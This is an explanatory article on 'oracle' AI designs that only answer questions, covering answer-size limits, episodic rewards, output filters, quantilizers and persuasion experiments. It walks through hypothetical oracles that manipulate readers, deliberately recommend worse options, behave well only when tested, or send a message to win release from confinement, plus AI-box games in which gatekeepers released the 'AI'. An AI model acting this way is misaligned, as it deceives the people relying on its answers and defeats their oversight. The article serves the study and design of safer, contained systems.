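# AI systems limited to answering questions: oracle designs and bounded interaction

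## What it means to limit an AI system to answering questions

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended influence on the world is through its answers to questions. People decide what to do with those answers. The design responds to the worry that people may be unable to correct a system much more capable than its makers if its goals differ from human goals and it can act freely. An oracle has no robot arms, bank account or control over other machines, so its designers hope to keep much of the benefit of such a system, such as a forecast, a proof or a promising drug, at much less risk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main paper on the subject, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

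The name "oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained that people kept reinventing the idea, and that they nearly always began by asking why the AI couldn't just answer questions, so that it would need no goals at all.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

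Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other kinds of system, which Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. To see how they differ, suppose a research group has 1,024 candidate compounds for a lung disease and enough money to test only one in a clinical trial.

When asked for a lung disease treatment, an oracle names a compound and stops. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. If told to find a treatment, it would order the compounds, book the laboratory, run the experiments and report back. A *sovereign* acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. If its objective were to reduce lung disease, it would choose its own projects for years.

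A *tool*, in Bostrom's definition, is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent critic of the early AI safety movement, had argued for such systems in 2012, in a passage that Grace reproduced in *Superintelligence 16*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route changes the settings and looks at another. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent differ in the last step of the program. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays the calculation, the action's likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. For the lung disease, a tool would print the compounds with their scores and the reasons for them. Karnofsky thought a tool safer than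 an oracle because a tool has no goals that trickery could serve. The oracles he had read about had goals of their own, and people either held them in a box by force or had to design them very carefully to be helpful.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a tool AI that avoids catastrophe did not seem easy to specify formally. In an older essay about oracles, which LessWrong summarises, he had argued that answering a hard question already requires a goal of some kind. Very few of the possible answers are correct, so a system that reliably finds them must be steering its own thinking by deciding what to learn and what to discard, and more computing power would help it do so. Grace read Bostrom as similarly assuming that a powerful tool would work by searching, and she doubted that searching alone makes a system dangerous. A system can search hard and still choose its outputs for their accuracy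 as descriptions, regardless of their effects. That seems right, and it makes the standard by which a system picks an answer more important to examine than whether it searches.

The four kinds overlap. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool or a goal-driven agent that acts only through its answers. He also thought that each kind could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle could get things built by supplying blueprints to obedient engineers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, classifies oracles as a type of genie. A commenter there noted that "oracle" has a different meaning in computability theory, where it is a black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one that no computer could solve.

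Defining an oracle by its communication channel avoids most of these disputes but leaves its goals unspecified. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, define oracles as AIs that can only send and receive messages. Their proposed experiment depends on this definition including both helpful and deceptive AIs. A chess player would receive advice from a narrow AI without knowing whether it supports the player or gives deceptively bad advice to make the player lose.

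The word "intended" also matters in the definition, because an oracle is useful only if people act on its answers, and it changes the world when they do. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubt that a clean definition exists, since many ordinary systems, and people working without machines, also make predictions that alter events.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, argues that this restriction makes the safety problem easier because people with different values would agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI and call the result safe, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is much shorter than a full specification of human values.

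Luke Muehlhauser's classification of oracles, summarised on LessWrong, leads to the opposite conclusion for any oracle with goals. Such a system could have deep effects even through a narrow channel, so it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones. Builders who could achieve that would not need an oracle. Muehlhauser also divided goalless systems by what people ask of them. An *advisor* answers "what ought the hospital to do about lung disease?", a *question-answerer* answers "which of these compounds slows it?", and a *predictor* gives probabilities for future data, such as the readings from a trial. He put the advisor in the same class of difficulty as an AI with human values, because its answers depend on what people ought to want. The argument from agreement therefore holds best for narrow factual questions. For other questions, designers need further limits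 to substitute for shared values.

### What a design can limit

The first limit is on the kinds of action the system can take. The lung-disease oracle can only send text, so it can recommend compound 417 but cannot order a batch, write to a manufacturer or enrol a patient. This limit does not stop the oracle from persuading people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* still counts the limit as a definite achievement, because it removes the many ways out of its box that a very capable system would have if it had access to manufacturing.

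Designers can also limit the size of an answer, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible answers, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ of them. "Will compound 417 slow the disease?", answered only yes or no, takes one bit. Naming one compound out of 1,024 takes ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A ten-page essay on the biology of the disease takes tens of thousands. The low-bandwidth oracle applies this limit strictly, because it must choose its answer from a short permitted list. Small answers make manipulation slower, but they also tell people less. The companion paper compares an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" with one that gives a probability to three significant figures. There are 900 such figures between 10.0% and 99.9%, or nearly ten bits. The probability therefore leaves far more room for a hidden message, but it may also spare people several follow-up questions.

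Those follow-up questions matter because small answers add up. The research group could ask whether the best compound is among the first 512 of the 1,024, then keep halving the remaining list. After ten one-bit replies, it would have the same ten bits as if the oracle had named the compound outright. A query budget, a fixed limit on how many questions people may ask or how many turns a conversation may have, caps the total information they can get. With three yes-or-no questions, the group could narrow the 1,024 compounds to 128 and would have to find the best of those itself.

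Whether a system remembers its answers is a separate matter from how many questions it answers. Suppose the group asks about toxicity on Monday and about dosage on Tuesday. If operators reset the system overnight, it has no record on Tuesday of Monday's answer, which should, according to the companion paper, prevent certain kinds of long-term plan. But the group remembers the answer, and its next question may reveal much of it. According to the same paper, a very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question, and its operators would have no way of measuring how much.

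All of these limits restrict what leaves the system or what carries over from one question to the next, while the choice of reward affects which answer the system gives. A reward is a number that a person or a program assigns to an output, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An episode runs from a question to the reward for its answer, after which operators reset or stop the system. If the group scores a forecast about compound 417 against the result of an eighteen-month trial, the episode lasts eighteen months. If doctors score the answer on the spot by how convincing they find it, the episode lasts minutes, and training favours convincing answers whether or not they are true.

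Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model the oracle as a system that picks whichever output brings the most reward. They chose this pessimistic assumption because a design that is safe under it should also be safe for milder systems. Their low-bandwidth design requires the reward to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer and not on the state of the world many questions later. Without that condition, an oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. It is less certain that training reliably produces a system that optimizes only for the current episode. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many training procedures do this by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

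Other designs change the reward more radically. The counterfactual oracle receives reward only when people do not see its answer and a program scores it. The Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, is a predictor whose training does not depend on the effects of its answers.

A limit on who may ask questions restricts the people who use the oracle. A question about which compound protects lung tissue differs by only a word or two from a question about which compound destroys it, and an oracle that works perfectly could answer both. Bostrom listed misuse among the dangers of oracles for this reason. The hospital might let only the research group submit questions, or require a second person to approve each one. No restriction on the machine's own goals would prevent this misuse, because the harmful goal belongs to the person asking.

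Some of the limits are better understood than others. According to the companion paper, designers probably already had a good idea of how to confine a system physically, and the most valuable research would be on motivation, where even partial progress would help.

### The architecture of 2012

Nobody in 2012 knew how an oracle would work internally, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom based their analysis on three broad assumptions about its architecture. They assumed that the oracle would run on a confined physical substrate, such as a computer, that people could easily shut it down and reset it to a chosen state, and that its background knowledge would be kept in a separate read-only store that operators could connect or detach.

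The assumption about the substrate gives the word "box" a meaning because it provides something physical to enclose. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) in a concrete bunker, perhaps with high explosives and a gatekeeper willing to set them off. Software is harder to confine because it can exist in more than one place. A rule that forbids the oracle to leave its box must therefore define what counts as the oracle. The paper's candidates include the machine itself, exact copies of its code, slightly altered copies, other code that behaves the same way, and collections of smaller programs that together do what the oracle would do.

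Easy shutdown and reset make episodes and memory limits possible. Because the store is detachable, operators can wipe what the system has worked out without losing the library it works from. They can also choose what the library contains. The research group could connect biochemistry and clinical records but leave out psychology and anything about the hospital's staff. If the store is read-only, the oracle also cannot leave notes in it to use after a reset.

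Present-day language models fit these assumptions unevenly. The reset described in the 2012 paper is easy, since operators can restart a model from a saved copy in a known state. The physical substrate may be a data centre serving many users at once, so the box would have to be large. The knowledge store is the poorest match. A language model's facts and reasoning skill sit in the same numerical parameters, so no one can disconnect its knowledge of psychology and keep its knowledge of chemistry. A separate database that the model consults comes closer to what the paper describes, but it only supplements what the model learned in training.

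A language model that takes questions and returns text, with no connection to anything beyond the reader's screen, would qualify as an oracle, and Rubi and Johannes count generative models among the types of oracle. A 2026 chatbot that uses tools would not qualify. It can search the web, run code and edit files, and with the right permissions it can send messages or buy things. Asked about the 1,024 compounds, it might query several databases, write and run a program that simulates how each molecule binds to a protein, and email the results to a colleague. These actions have effects even if nobody reads the answer, and even a web search sends a request to somebody else's server. Such a chatbot is closer to what Bostrom calls a genie, because it carries out a command and waits for the next. Without its tools it would be an oracle, though it could still give long answers to any number of questions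 from anyone with an account.

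## How an answer alone can do harm

An oracle that returns nothing but text can affect the world only through the people who read it. The argument that this is still dangerous has four premises:

1. The system has preferences about the world, beyond giving a correct answer.
2. Its answers influence what people do.
3. Some answer it could give would serve those preferences better than the honest one.
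4. It can find that answer.

A system that meets all four conditions, and chooses its outputs by its preferences, will not answer honestly. For example, the research group with 1,024 compounds can pay for only one trial. Suppose training gave its oracle a preference for being consulted often. Testing compound 417, the best candidate, would answer the group's question, while testing compound 212 would give ambiguous results and lead to months of further questions. If the oracle can foresee this, it will recommend 212 and give plausible reasons. The group asked because it did not know which compound was best, so it would have trouble noticing that the recommendation was wrong.

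Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the argument to a single decision, in which an oracle responds to a question by choosing one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, good and bad, while e is a message that eventually leads people to release the system from confinement. By assumption, e earns the maximum reward and every other output earns less, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses e. Grading the ordinary answers more carefully does not help, because even the best of them earns less than e. Designers have to remove e from the set or ensure that release earns no reward.

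In this model e always works. If it can fail, the oracle's choice depends on how much release earns. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 and a failed attempt earns 0. If release earns 1, the oracle gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%. If release earns 100, any chance above 0.9% is enough. A cap on the total reward a system can ever collect would therefore make even a very capable oracle less inclined to risk an attempt.

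### Whether a question-answerer has preferences

The argument can still hold if oracles are tools in Karnofsky's sense, with no goals for trickery to serve, as long as some process selects answers for their effects on readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give news aggregators as an existing example of very weak manipulative oracles, since these programs deliver stories that reinforce what a reader already thinks, which they can do without a plan.

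Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, produced this kind of selection on purpose. They used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift a reader's opinion. At each turn a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With open-source models, this step raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers told the models to be persuasive both with and without this step, so the extra effect came from the selection alone. Training on readers' approval could do something similar by accident.

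Preferences could also arise less visibly. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a model that pursues the intended objective throughout training and switches to a different one in use. They think this is unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large ones, so it is a reason for caution but not evidence about any existing system. Overall, the premise looks weak for a system that learns only to predict data its answers cannot affect, and fairly strong for one that learns from its readers' reactions.

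### How far text moves its readers

The same 2025 experiments, run by the UK AI Security Institute with several universities, also measured influence directly. They involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten turns with a model that was trying to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The researchers calculated the effect as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

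Some participants instead read a single persuasive message of 200 words, with no chance to reply. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points (52%). A single message therefore had about 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.5. A rule of one question and one reply would have removed about a third of the influence.

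*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Institute and Oxford, compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

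| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points, against a neutral chat) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. The AI was also more persuasive in an experiment where people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

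In one condition of the 2026 experiments, the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, so it wrote about 55 words per reply in 92 seconds instead of 294 words in under a second. It lost its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were, and it kept about 70% of its unrestricted effect. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Both limits are also very loose by the standards of a low-bandwidth oracle. A 55-word reply has room for an argument, and neither set of experiments tested an answer as short as a compound's name, which is too short to contain one.

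The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers in 2025 instructed a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The answer that best serves a hidden aim may therefore contain only true sentences, chosen and arranged to lead the reader one way, and checking each sentence separately would not reveal this.

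These effects fade. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect on agreement had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting changes in opinion, but less so about oracles, because people often act on an answer soon after reading it, as a research group might when choosing its compound.

### Whether trained readers would resist

No experiment in either series tested readers who had been trained or warned. The coaching in 2026 went to the persuaders, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The evidence on resistance is therefore indirect, and most of it is discouraging. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about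 the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A much older and smaller test did involve forewarned people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky played a confined AI while volunteers acted as gatekeepers, who would earn $10 for refusing to release him. The gatekeepers knew he wanted to be released, and three out of five let him out. Five informal games with $10 at stake cannot establish a rate, but they are some evidence that knowing the other party's aim is not enough protection.

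Political opinions may be easier to shift than a chemist's view of a molecule. The participants in 2026 also had a median of 14 minutes and no colleagues to consult. A research group could wait a week, ask a second expert and look up the sources. These precautions seem more promising than training people to spot manipulation, because they do not depend on anyone noticing it, but the persuasion experiments did not test them.

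### What the worst-case assumption can show

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that it was unclear how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions users would take. They avoided these questions by assuming an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, which is certain to find a manipulative answer, e, if one exists. This pessimistic assumption helps show that a design is safe, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous an ordinary oracle would be. The oracle in their model chooses e because they included it among the possible answers and gave it the highest reward.

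Measurements of current systems suggest that persuasiveness increases more gradually. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. Combining the most effective model, prompt and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. Information about the individual reader added only 0.43 points, so an oracle that knew nothing about the hospital's staff would have lost little of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. But these findings concern systems within reach of human ability, whereas people proposed oracles as a way to use systems far beyond it. Extrapolating from opinion surveys to such a system is a guess, so the worst-case assumption is reasonable.

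The assumption also leaves mistakes out of the decision model, because an arbitrarily intelligent oracle never gives a wrong answer by accident.

### Harm without manipulation

Real systems make many mistakes. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and 62% of those made by one version of GPT-4o told to argue from facts and evidence. The group loses the same trial whether an oracle ranks compound 212 above 417 sincerely or for its own ends, but the remedies differ. Honest errors are not concentrated in the answers that nobody will check, so testing a sample gives a fair idea of how common they are. A manipulative oracle could answer accurately whenever it expected a test. It could also choose errors that all push in one direction, while honest errors in different answers may partly cancel out.

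A true answer can be harmful too. Suppose the hospital asks why its records system keeps crashing, and the oracle correctly describes a flaw that thousands of other hospitals share. If the hospital posts the explanation online before anyone has fixed the flaw, it has told every attacker where to look. Neither the oracle nor the hospital meant any harm, which separates this case from deliberate misuse by an owner. Rewarding accuracy more strictly would make the problem worse, since a more accurate description of the flaw is also more useful to an attacker. (A forecast can do damage in yet another way, by bringing about the event it predicts.)

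Dependence on an oracle builds up over many answers, all of which may be correct. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises the possibility that a system could become so important to an economy or a society that people would not dare to switch it off, whatever it did. The paper offers no data for this, but a smaller example shows how it could happen. After five years of good recommendations, a hospital might stop running its own screening tests, and the people who knew how to run them might leave. Switching the oracle off would then leave the hospital with no recommendations at all. This could happen even if the oracle had no preferences, and limiting the length of its answers would not prevent it. Dependence also makes errors and manipulation more harmful, since fewer people remain who could catch them.

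### Whether a program could screen answers for harm

If readers cannot be relied on, a computer might check the oracle's behaviour instead. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no general check of this kind can exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

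The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether running it will harm people. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out some harmful action. T runs in isolation and harms nobody, so the new program does harm if T finishes and does none if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether T ever finishes. No procedure can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that no one can guarantee its containment.

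The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but not one that correctly approves some programs and rejects any it cannot settle. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps, so no list of passed tests can establish it, though there may be a proof for a particular program. The usual method is to find a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harmful event. When a journal published the containment paper in 2021, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the result does not preclude practical work on safety.

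Engineers do verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues considered such restrictions but rejected them, because they thought a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to be free of them. This objection is weaker against an oracle, because its designers can restrict its output and leave the program unrestricted.

Melo and colleagues describe a design in which a second program, called a judge, examines each output. If the judge approves, the output goes through. If not, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. This works with any model that is certain to stop, and operators can ensure that a language model stops by capping its number of steps. For the research group, the judge could check each output against a list of the 1,024 compound names, and the group would receive "no answer" in place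 of anything not on the list. Checking a name against a list is a simple decidable problem, however complicated the system that produced the name.

The judge checks whether an answer is on the list, and compound 212 is. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. To use the filter, people must establish in advance that they could live with the consequences of every permitted answer. They can do that for 1,024 compounds that have each passed a toxicity screen, but not for every possible 200-word message, even though the number of such messages is finite. Approving answers one at a time may also not be enough if a program feeds each one back to the model and acts on the results, because the judge has not examined the answers' combined effect. If the group asks the oracle to write software, the answer is a program, so the halting problem applies again unless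 the group accepts only programs that come with a proof.

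## Limiting the size of an answer

A filter that passes only compound names stops an oracle from sending a persuasive essay, but the oracle can still name the wrong compound. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposed low-bandwidth oracle therefore combines a short list of permitted answers with a reward that depends on how well the chosen answer turns out. The shortest useful list has two entries, such as "yes" and "no". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) classes this restriction as "epistemic capability control".

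### One question from start to finish

Suppose an investor wants to know which of five stocks will grow most over the next year.

1. She writes the permitted list, L, which contains the names of the five stocks. The oracle has no part in choosing them.
2. Before asking anything, she fixes the reward that each possible result will earn.
3. The oracle sends one name from L, and a simple program blocks any other output.
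4. She buys that stock.
5. After a year, she ranks the five stocks by growth, and a program calculates the reward.
6. The episode ends, and operators reset or stop the oracle.

The reward for naming stock o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock, with 1 for the best. A list of five gives these rewards:

| Rank of the chosen stock | Calculation | Reward |
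|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5 − 1) / 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (5 − 2) / 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (5 − 3) / 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (5 − 4) / 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (5 − 5) / 4 | 0 |

Basing the reward on a stock's rank keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A stock that comes first with 12% growth gives the oracle the same reward as one that comes first with 300%, so the oracle gains nothing by gambling on a very large rise. The message e, which persuades people to release the oracle, is not on the list.

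The investor must also ask the oracle nothing more during the year. *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for good questions, specifies that nobody questions an oracle again until its episode has ended. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, a reader objected that relying on an episodic reward amounts to assuming the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward, so they can in theory define that reward as episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. If training fails to produce an oracle whose goals are confined to the current episode, the blocking program still limits the size of the answer.

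### When people act on the answer

The investor calculates the reward after she has bought the stock, and her purchase could affect the ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would be best with nobody told is still the best after people have read it and acted on it. In symbols, let r(x | o) be the rank of answer x when people act on answer o, and r(x | ∅) its rank when they see no answer at all. The question is top answer preserving if

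r(x | ∅) = 1 implies r(x | x) = 1.

An investor with £1,000 to spend on shares in large companies is asking a question that passes this test, because her purchase is too small to change how those shares rank. Suppose instead that a city asks which of five beaches will be least crowded on Saturday and publishes the reply. Without an announcement, the beaches would attract 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 people. If the announcement sends another 1,000 people to whichever beach the oracle names, that beach will have at least 1,200 people and be the most crowded. The question fails the test because every possible answer earns a reward of 0, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the beach that would have been quietest.

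Passing the test ensures that the true top answer earns the full reward, but other answers might earn it too. If a fund is large enough to push any stock it buys into first place, the oracle would earn the full reward of 1 for naming any of the five. The investor with £1,000 avoids this problem as well, since she cannot push a poor stock into first place.

### Scoring matters of judgement

Stocks have prices, so a program can rank them, but the answers to many useful questions have no such measure. *Contest* gives the example of a funder choosing among a million projects on AI safety. The funder cannot pay for every project and rank the results, but can score the oracle by funding only two. The oracle names a project, A. The funder picks another, B, at random, supports both for a year, and rewards the oracle if A seems to have done better.

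This comparison has the same expected reward as the stock-picking formula. Suppose there are five teams, and the oracle names the one that judges would rank third. That team would beat two of the other four, so if team B is drawn at random from those four, the oracle has a 2 in 4 chance of earning a reward of 1. In general, a team with rank r(A) would beat |L| − r(A) of the |L| − 1 others, so the expected reward is (|L| − r(A)) / (|L| − 1). The oracle therefore does best by naming the top team, even though the judges never see most of the ranking. The comparison requires the funder to give a second grant to the randomly drawn team.

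The draw has to be unpredictable, because if the oracle knew that B would be a weak team, it could name almost any other team and still win. The funder should also not tell the judges which team the oracle named, since they might favour it. Even then, the reward depends on what the judges think after a year, so a team that writes impressive reports may be a better choice for the oracle than one that does better research. The oracle can pick such a team from the list, but it cannot tell the team what to write.

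### What a short list guarantees

So far the argument has relied on the reward to make the oracle choose well, but a short list also gives some protection if the oracle is trying to do harm. Suppose the list has m answers, and let Dᵢ be the event that acting on answer i would lead to disaster. The list's writers do not know which answers, if any, are dangerous, but they judge the probability of each Dᵢ to be at most δ. If they picked an answer at random, the risk of disaster would be at most δ.

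A hostile oracle may know exactly which answers are dangerous, and it will choose one whenever the list contains one. The risk is then the probability that at least one answer on the list is dangerous. That probability cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₘ) ≤ P(D₁) + P(D₂) + … + P(Dₘ) ≤ mδ

Mathematicians call this a union bound. With δ at one in a million, the risk from a list of 32 answers (5 bits) is at most 32 in a million, or about one in 31,000. For a list of 1,024 answers (10 bits), it is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in 1,000. Each extra bit doubles the bound. The bound does not depend on the oracle's intelligence, so it holds even for the arbitrarily intelligent system that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed.

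The same inequality appears in statistics, where an analyst who looks at data before choosing a hypothesis may pick one that fits by chance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that if each of |Y| possible outputs is misleading for a random dataset with probability at most β, then an output chosen after seeing the data is misleading with probability at most |Y|β. The analyst's knowledge of the data corresponds to the oracle's inside knowledge, and in both cases a short list of possible outputs limits the harm that knowledge can do.

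The true risk may be well below mδ. It equals mδ only if no two answers would ever be dangerous in the same circumstances. If all 32 answers are dangerous in exactly the same circumstances, an oracle with inside knowledge is no more likely to give a dangerous answer than a random draw, and the risk stays at δ.

The bound also gives designers a way to decide how long a list of answers should be. The forum post *A BOXED AI* places the safe limit on an AI's output somewhere between 1 and 140,000 bits, a range too wide to help a designer much, and remarks that a single yes or no seems a poor return on the expense. Someone who will accept a risk of one in 10,000, and who trusts a δ of one in a million, can permit a list of 100 answers. The funder's million projects would be far too many, because mδ would equal 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The funder could instead have the oracle choose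 among 32 projects drawn at random. On average, the best of these outranks about 97% of the full million, so the funder loses fairly little by using the shorter list.

The list protects the group against rare disasters, such as a compound with a terrible effect that nobody foresaw, but not against ordinary bad advice. Most of the 1,024 compounds would probably fail in a trial. The chance that a given compound wastes the group's money might be 90%, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives no useful limit on the risk. The group still depends on the reward to protect it from a bad answer such as 212.

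### The connection with quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already obtained a similar guarantee for systems that take actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they should achieve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction, q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and its expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, while the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times.

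A quantilizer never selects any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a bound set out formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). When q is 0.1, a harmful action that a person would take once in a million times can therefore come up at most 10 times in a million. The same bound applies to an oracle that picks from a list of m answers. Choosing uniformly at random would select each answer with probability 1/m, and the oracle can raise that probability to at most 1, an increase by a factor of m. A list of 32 answers therefore gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/32.

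This suggests a way to get long answers through a narrow channel. The research group could ask 32 of its chemists to write a ten-page plan each and have the oracle choose one. The group would receive ten pages, but the oracle would contribute only five bits, and the chosen plan would be at most 32 times as likely to be disastrous as one drawn at random from the 32. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* similarly observes that the information in an AI's text is unlikely to match the capacity of the channel that carries it. KL-divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. An oracle that always picks a particular plan from the 32 diverges from a random draw by exactly five bits, however long the plans are.

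The two designs differ in what enforces the limit. A quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the system inside carries out the random sampling as specified, while a program that blocks every answer that isn't on the list works without the oracle's cooperation.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a score that only roughly matched the designer's goal. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so a program that maximised the score made the robot lean over and fall. The quantilizers achieved more of the real goal than the maximisers did in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did clearly better in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. A guarantee against large losses therefore does not ensure good results, and the same caution applies to limiting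 an answer to a short list.

### Who vets the list

The bound assumes that people can examine every answer on the list and that the oracle did not help write it. If the research group cannot vet all 1,024 compounds, it might ask the oracle for a shortlist of 32. The final choice among 32 would carry five bits, but the shortlist could carry about 200 more because there are so many ways to pick 32 compounds from 1,024. A hostile oracle could fill the shortlist with dangerous compounds, and the group's original δ would no longer apply to it. The group should write the shortlist without the oracle or choose it at random.

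A limit on answer size should also count everything the oracle can vary. If the oracle chooses from a list of 32 names but can decline to answer, it has 33 possible responses. If it can choose which second of a minute to reply in, and people notice the timing, then 32 names and 60 possible times make 1,920 distinguishable messages, or nearly 11 bits. Operators can remove the choice of timing by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

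The chess experiment that Miller and colleagues propose shows why even a very short list of permitted answers needs vetting. In one version, the oracle could suggest only a single move, so the list would be the few dozen legal moves. Some legal moves are blunders, and a deceptive oracle could suggest ones that look strong but lose the game several turns later. Other versions would let oracles suggest several moves or give reasons for them, to test how much the length of a message matters. To see whether the advice influences the player, Miller and colleagues would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed. An investor could take the same precaution by writing down her own choice of stock before consulting an oracle.

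### Whether anyone can estimate δ

An estimate that an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unprecedented disaster has to come from an argument, because no one can test the answer a million times. That argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is the probability assuming the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. They use risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

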